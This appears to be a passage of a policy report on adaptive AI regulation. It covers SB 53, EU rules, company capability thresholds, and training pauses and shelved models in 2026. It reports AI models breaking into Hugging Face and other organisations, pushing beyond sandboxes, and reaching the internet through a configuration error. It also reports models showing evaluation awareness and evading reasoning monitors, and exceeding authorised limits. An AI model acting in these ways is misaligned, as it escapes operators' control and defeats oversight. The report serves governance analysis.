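| Start drafting a law at the warning, which takes 24 months | 9 of 25 | Whenever doubling takes 4 months or less, and in some slower futures |
| Keep a drafted rule ready, which takes 6 months to apply | 23 of 25 | When doubling takes 3 or 4 months and the danger is one doubling away |
| Keep a drafted rule ready and set the warning one doubling earlier | 25 of 25 | In none of these futures |

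The first policy works in 36% of the futures, but that is not its chance of success, because nobody has said how likely each future is. The last column is more useful because two officials who disagree about the speed of AI progress can still agree that a drafted rule works in nearly every future either of them expects. The drawback of the earlier warning is that the government may restrict AI and then see progress stall before the danger arrives. The test also covers only the futures on the list, so it would miss a sudden jump in ability that gave no warning.

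Water planners have used the method, including in a 2012 US government study of the Colorado River. The analysts in that study had decades of river records and established models of the reservoirs. An analyst of AI policy would have to guess many of the relationships between variables as well as the numbers.

### Adaptation pathways and the Thames

Adaptation pathways are a way of planning measures in sequence. For each measure, planners work out how much change it can cope with and which measures could replace it later. They then choose a first step that keeps good later steps open. They must start each new measure before the old one fails, so for flood defences the time to start is when

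sea-level rise = limit of the present defences − yearly rise × years needed to build new ones

Suppose the present sea defences can cope with a rise of 90 cm and new ones take 30 years to build. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year, work must start when it has risen by 60 cm. If it rises by 1.5 cm a year, work must start at 45 cm.

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency adopted in 2012, protects more than a million people in and around London. The agency planned for the sea to rise about 90 cm by 2100 but checked that its options could be extended to deal with 2.7 metres. It would first maintain the existing walls and the Thames Barrier, then raise the walls, and only later choose between improving the barrier and building another. The improved or new barrier would be ready by about 2070, and the agency would keep the necessary land free in the meantime. It monitors ten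 indicators, including sea level and the condition of the walls, and carries out a full review about every ten years. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency can bring the later steps forward.

The first full review led the agency in 2023 to move the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, partly because the barrier becomes less reliable if it has to close too often.

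A regulator could plan AI rules in a similar sequence, for example from reporting to outside audits and then to licences. But AI progress is harder to track than sea level, which is easy to measure and rises over decades. Using its usual method, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at between 5 and 40 hours, a range of three doublings. At four months per doubling, the regulator could not tell to within a year how far along the pathway AI already was.

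### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues found a much easier way to insert foreign genes into bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do such work.

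In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses. They had no evidence that anyone had been harmed. Researchers appear to have complied.

About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that became stricter as the estimated danger rose. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do at all.

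The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. Laboratories that broke them could lose their grants. Researchers then tested the danger by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. They found the DNA far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. Specialists in infectious disease also concluded that the standard laboratory strain could not easily become one that causes epidemics.

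NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially at the start of 1979 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. In 1982 US regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria. No known outbreak has come from this research.

If the experiments were never dangerous, the precautions slowed useful work needlessly. But nobody could have known that in 1974, and the delay stayed fairly small because NIH could loosen its guidelines without a new law. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have written controls into law, but passed none. The organisers of Asilomar kept the agenda narrow, leaving out biological weapons and most ethical questions, so its success offers little guidance on how to settle those issues.

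AI has some of the features that made this possible. Leading researchers have warned about the risks of their own field, only a few companies can build the most capable models, and those companies can match their precautions to the estimated danger. However, they don't depend on a public funder that can withdraw their grants, and they have no equivalent of a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory. The biologists were also using essentially the same laboratory strain in 1979 as in 1975, so each reassuring result still applied. Reassuring tests of an AI model are much weaker evidence about the safety of its successor, which may have different capabilities.

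### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have yearly revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year
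- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model
- send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
- refrain from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger.

The company largely writes its own safety rules, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy.

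The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. Only the legislature can change those definitions. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but lawmakers removed that power to answer opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

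In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the law "lacks updateability". It notes that many state legislatures pass hundreds of substantive bills a year. Congress passes far fewer, so a yearly recommendation to update the law would probably achieve less there.

The first serious attempt to revise SB 53 began before the first scheduled report and partly concerned a definition that the yearly review does not cover. Under the law, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A company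 could therefore argue that it need not report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. In 2025, also in response to opposition, lawmakers had limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked for a stronger law, including mandatory monitoring of models during training and evaluation. On 18 September Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes, including a wider definition of incidents and a "kill switch". The officials recommended that the state should license auditors, require incident reports within 48 hours, and have the power to order emergency shutdowns, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes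 emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would investigate and update their safety guidance after each shutdown order.

None of this is binding yet. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that by 1 December four lawmakers had drafted bills from the recommendations, and that Newsom planned another order so that agencies could prepare before the bills passed. SB 53 itself has therefore not been revised, although revisions have been proposed. The recommendations took two months, but only because public failures had already created pressure for them. McCray and colleagues call this pattern "reality bites back" and contrast it with planned adaptation.

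### The EU's threshold, sandboxes and expiry dates

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power than SB 53 does. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period, normally three months. In California, the law stays as it is unless legislators act. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies as a difference from American bills. This power could partly compensate for compute thresholds becoming outdated.

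The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold so far. The Act's main revision postponed the duties for high-risk systems, largely because technical standards were late, so it was closer to changing a rule without learning than to planned adaptation.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company can test a product under adjusted rules or with close guidance from the regulator. Britain's financial regulator opened the best-known one in 2016, and the AI Act requires every EU country to provide at least one for AI. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020) that firms in the British sandbox went on to raise about 15% more capital. This benefits the firms, but it doesn't show that the regulator wrote better rules afterwards.

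Utah's 2024 AI law was due to expire after one year. It required some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with AI, and it set up a sandbox, run by a new office that can ease rules for companies testing AI products. In 2025 lawmakers extended the law to 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty. They also passed rules for mental health chatbots, which the office had studied. This was a real revision, though the duties involved were fairly modest.

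| Rule | What starts a review | Who can change it | If nobody acts | Revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air pollution limits | Five-year deadline | EPA | Old limit stays, but people can sue | Several times |
| Thames plan | Regular reviews and ten indicators | Environment Agency | Old dates stay | In 2023 |
| SB 53's definitions | Yearly report | Legislature | Old definitions stay | Not yet |
| EU compute threshold | Commission's own judgement | Commission, unless legislators object | Old threshold stays | Apparently not |
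| Utah's AI law | Expiry date | Legislature | Law lapses | In 2025 |

Lawmakers can also put an expiry date on a permission instead of a restriction. EU pesticide approvals lapse after a fixed number of years unless the maker applies for renewal and supplies up-to-date evidence. If regulators did the same for AI, a developer would have to keep showing that a model was safe enough to stay on the market. That would demand much more of developers than anything in SB 53.

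### Planning what the state must be able to do

A trigger is of little use if nobody can act on it. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose that governments also work out which abilities they would need across many possible AI crises. For example, a government can check now who would detect it if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, which agency would take charge, and whether the government has the legal power to shut the computers down. It can do this without knowing how likely the event is.

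The British government ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease before or without showing symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. To avoid planning around one favoured scenario, Mengesha and colleagues consider four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They describe each kind with three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, and choose a scenario for each of the eight combinations. Raters then judge whether a given government power would apply in each scenario, whether officials could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it might do to others.

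A government can then apply different rules to the same ratings, such as favouring powers that help in many scenarios or those that matter most in the worst ones. In a pilot, most of these rules ranked the same powers near the top, especially those to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries. The exception, a rule that counted only decisive measures, ranked the power to contain a deployed model first. If the agreement among the other rules is confirmed, officials could start preparing before they decide how cautious to be.

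The pilot covered only 13 of 65 government abilities, though, and the research team rated each one at most twice. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the ranking tentative. The method shows which abilities a government would need, but not whether it has them.

### Stability, lobbying and skipped reviews

Companies need to know what rules they will face. If a company spends $30 million on a system to meet a rule, the system costs $3 million a year if the rule lasts ten years but $15 million a year if it lasts two. McCray and colleagues suspect that many firms would rather have a poor rule than a changing one. This concern seems weaker for rules about AI models than for rules about data centres, because developers replace models every few months anyway. A government can also keep the schedule and method of review fixed while changing the numbers in the rule. Some companies want changes,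 as OpenAI's request in August showed.

Every review is also a chance for lobbying. Companies can afford to contest the same rule repeatedly, while public-interest groups may run out of money. Opponents weakened SB 53's revision procedure before the bill became law. Separating the people who assess evidence from those who change the rule helps only if the assessors are independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters. California's advisers therefore suggest considering whether the state, instead of the companies, should assign auditors.

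Officials may not hold the reviews. Agency staff told McCray and colleagues that writing new rules already stretched their budgets. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that public bodies review their AI controls on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months. Nobody has tested the proposal, and agencies that can't complete a review every five years are unlikely to keep up with quarterly ones. A right to sue over missed deadlines has worked for air pollution, though slowly. Setting a date when a rule expires may be more effective, if the people who would lose from its expiry have enough influence to get a decision.

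### Errors that cannot be corrected

Adaptive regulation depends on people surviving their mistakes and being able to change course afterwards. Investigators can make flying safer after a crash because the other aircraft are still there to fix. Reviewing the rules cannot reverse a catastrophe, or withdraw a dangerous model's weights once they are public.

The order of the steps therefore matters. The biologists began with tight restrictions and loosened them as evidence came in, so their likeliest mistake was to delay useful research. A government that begins with light rules and tightens them after incidents risks allowing harm that it may not be able to undo. However, officials who start with strict rules may keep them long after the reason for them has gone. Starting strict is easiest to justify for irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights, because a developer who waits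 can still publish them later.

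## Capability thresholds in practice

AI companies have written triggers of this kind into their own policies since 2023. A company promises to have a named safeguard in place if one of its models has a certain dangerous ability. Karnofsky (2024), who wrote about these promises for the Carnegie Endowment and later joined Anthropic, calls them if-then commitments. In his fuller version, the company also promises to delay the model if the safeguard is not ready.

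An if-then commitment is precautionary because it applies before the model has harmed anyone, and adaptive because it takes effect only when a test result comes in. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents it as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing development unnecessarily. It requires a test, a threshold, a safeguard and someone who must act, but no agreed forecast of when a dangerous ability will appear. The default is also stricter than in most adaptive laws, because the company must hold the model back until the safeguard is ready and so gains nothing by stalling.

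### Two thresholds, from definition to consequence

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2025, a model crossed a weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Staff tested leading models for this ability, and the chief executive and a designated officer decided what the results meant.

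A model that crossed the threshold had to meet the AI Safety Level 3 standard, which required filters and monitoring against misuse and stronger security against theft of the weights. If Anthropic could not meet the standard, it had to withhold the model. The original policy also restricted training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" whenever scaling outstripped the company's ability to comply with its safety procedures.

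OpenAI's framework has two levels for computer attacks. A model is at the High level if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is at the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, without human help.
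- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High capability threshold needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require.

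Both definitions leave a lot to the judgement of the company that wants to sell the model. The company decides what counts as "significantly" helping a novice, how many systems are "many", and when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

### How early a trigger has to be

Safeguards take time to build, and models keep improving in the meantime. If ability doubles every d months and a safeguard takes R months to build, ability grows by a factor of 2^(R/d) before the safeguard is ready. To finish in time, the developer must start at

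trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−R/d)

If a safeguard takes 12 months to complete, the trigger must be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level when ability doubles every four months, and at about 30% when it doubles every seven. The trigger must be lower still to allow for gaps between tests, because a model may cross it just after a test. With a test every six months, up to 18 months can pass between the crossing and the completion of the safeguard.

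| | Ability doubles every 4 months | Ability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard takes 3 months | 59% of the dangerous level | 74% |
| Safeguard takes 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |
| Safeguard takes 12 months, tests every 6 months | 4% | 17% |

Some if-then commitments require a forecast. If a company hopes never to stop, it has to set its trigger before the dangerous level of capability, so it must guess how fast capabilities will grow. It can avoid that guess by setting the trigger at the dangerous level itself, but only if it is willing to stop for as long as necessary.

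The formula also requires a scale on which "one-eighth of the dangerous level" has a clear meaning. METR's time horizon is the closest to such a scale. Suppose the danger begins at 160 hours and a safeguard takes a year to put in place. The trigger is then 20 hours if the horizon doubles every four months and 49 hours if it doubles every seven. METR's usual estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 5 to 40 hours, so a company using the 20-hour trigger could not have told whether the model had passed it.

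OpenAI's Critical threshold has no such scale, because a browser break-in can't be measured in fractions. Companies mostly deal with this by describing a milder ability in words and treating it as a warning. OpenAI first treated a model as High for computer attacks in February 2026 and declared one Critical on 1 September, about seven months later. If the safeguards for a Critical model had taken a year to build, a company that started at the warning would have finished them about five months late.

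### When tests cannot rule out danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the Level 3 safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model crossed the weapons threshold, although it had not established that it did. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2025, as the company's models approached the High level for biology, it set out plans to strengthen its safeguards. In July OpenAI treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as High for biology without definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

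Both companies treated a threshold as crossed until they could show otherwise, which mildly shifts the burden of proof. Doing so was fairly easy because the safeguards were ready and most customers never ask a chatbot about pathogens, but it becomes harder when the safeguard is expensive. As models improve, fewer tests can rule out danger, so a company that follows this practice consistently will eventually apply its strictest safeguards to every leading model.

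On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Although no one had confirmed the danger, the written threshold led the company to pause internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and to extend monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

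OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore wrote a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer itself.

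OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections, and OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of manipulative requests for help with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts on Astra would still succeed about 59% of the time. Other layers, such as filters and checks on risky accounts, should lower that figure, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

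OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence if Astra knew it was being tested. thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra was already highly aware of evaluations. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also classed as Critical, showed more signs of this awareness and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Such monitoring is one of the main safeguards for Critical models, so a company may have to replace a safeguard after meeting the threshold's requirements.

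Anthropic's threshold for AI research has been harder to apply. The 2025 version of its policy defined "dramatic acceleration" as fitting two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one year. After METR's November assessment, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra concluded that models had probably already crossed the threshold, in a comment that thezvi quotes. METR's estimate of about 2 does not settle this, because it uses a different baseline, March 2024 to October 2025.

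METR and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic promised a report on how well the company is following its policy. Readers will find it hard to judge whether METR or Anthropic is right about the threshold while so much of METR's evidence remains redacted.

### Anthropic gives up its pause pledge

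Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and committed the company to pause if it could not provide those safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. According to the news site Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

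In return, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In Casper and colleagues' terms, the company moved from a substantive rule towards a process rule. The change has produced some information, including METR's public disagreement about the July models, which came from a review of one of these reports.

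The company's main reason was competition. Firstpost quotes a statement citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument has some merit. If one careful company stops and its rivals don't, the dangerous ability arrives almost as soon, in models from companies that may take less care.

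But Anthropic had competitors when it made the promise, and a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would set the company back. Making the promise apply only while the company is ahead also limits how long a pause can last. A company with a three-month lead will lose it after pausing for about three months. If the missing safeguard takes a year to build, the promise will lapse about nine months before the safeguard is ready.

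In April 2025 OpenAI had already said that it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But if every company has a clause like this, the least careful company can give all the others grounds to loosen their requirements.

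In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. People also disputed how firm the promise had been, though its original wording supports the critics. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one contributor accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause unilaterally. Another replied that this was more than an impression, because Anthropic employees had told him so more than a dozen times.

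Under California's SB 53, a large developer can make such changes to its safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic's policy had reached Version 3.4 by 8 July. Adaptive regulation requires frequent revision, but here the companies that must follow the rules also revise them.

The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that AI companies honour the commitments they would have made in 2020, such as a promise to stop if a model deceived people or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done or nearly done these things, and companies have carried on. The proposal goes too far if the 2020 rules were wrong, since a model that deceives someone in a contrived experiment may not be very dangerous. But a company will be tempted to decide that a threshold was badly written just as its models reach it.

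### What stopped work in 2026

The companies stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly for reasons they had not set down as thresholds. For models below the Critical level, OpenAI's framework concentrated on safeguards before release, so it offered little protection against accidents during internal testing, such as the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools.

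Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped its leading models from running code or using internet-capable tools on its research computers, then let workloads resume one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It attributed the slowdown to both the attack and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI then began to rewrite the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

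OpenAI described another unexpected problem its staff had met that summer, with a model that could work on one goal for a very long time. Earlier models stopped and reported back when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they run. This one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. A threshold based on how well a model can attack computers might not register this persistence.

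On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, but OpenAI said they found no easy route that they could also hide from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed work on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

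The public learned of the restart on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

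OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026) reported on 29 September. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed the model among those the company was holding back to meet its safety standards. By then the decision mattered less to customers, because OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra the day before, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes.

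Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it announced a longer delay, which no incident had caused. It postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided to require better alignment and security for them (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

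| What stopped | Trigger | Written threshold? | Length and latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release | Hugging Face attack and evidence about Astra | Partly | Two weeks; over by 18 August |
| OpenAI: largest planned training run | The same | Partly | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | No | 11 days; resumed on 1 October |
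| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Behaviour in internal tests | No known capability threshold | Held back as of 18 November; successor released |
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Followed three break-ins during tests | No | Several weeks for the training environments |
| Anthropic: first stage of training its next model | The company raised its own standard | No | At least six weeks; due to start in January 2027 |

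### Promises under competition

The companies can fairly say that these decisions involved sacrifices. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also accepted research delays that no law required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that one company's good practices spread to others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Companies become more interested in a safety practice when recruits who turned them down say they chose Anthropic because of it. OpenAI did promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. The companies also responded to dangers that their thresholds had missed, which a written rule alone would not have made them do.

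Critics reply that outsiders can't check most of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a TechTrenches blog post about Anthropic's November delay, points out that the original start date was never public and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The blogger still believes Anthropic delayed something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November.

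Amodei says that a leading company has more influence over the others but admits that it also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the influence does not justify the speedup, because Anthropic's highest safety standards are still far too low and its progress pushes others to go faster. Neither side can show what rivals would have done if Anthropic had held back or never existed.

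Voluntary commitments have worked best where the safeguard was ready or only weeks away. Companies added filters in 2025 without proof of danger, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra within a day of deciding that it could not rule out the Critical level. The pauses in training lasted days or weeks, and the longest delay was to a release. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months, according to TechTrenches. That is a substantial sacrifice, but Anthropic could keep using the model internally and training others.

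No company has yet had to stop for a year because a safeguard did not exist, and Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to stop in that situation. Amodei writes that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He also says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a pause that depends on having a lead could not last much longer.

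He now wants a law that would block training or release when models reach capability thresholds without matching safety improvements. This would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone, at least among companies in the same country, and would prevent a company from dropping the rule when it becomes expensive. Officials would still need their own access to the models and people able to test them. Otherwise they would have to take each company's word on whether it had crossed a threshold.
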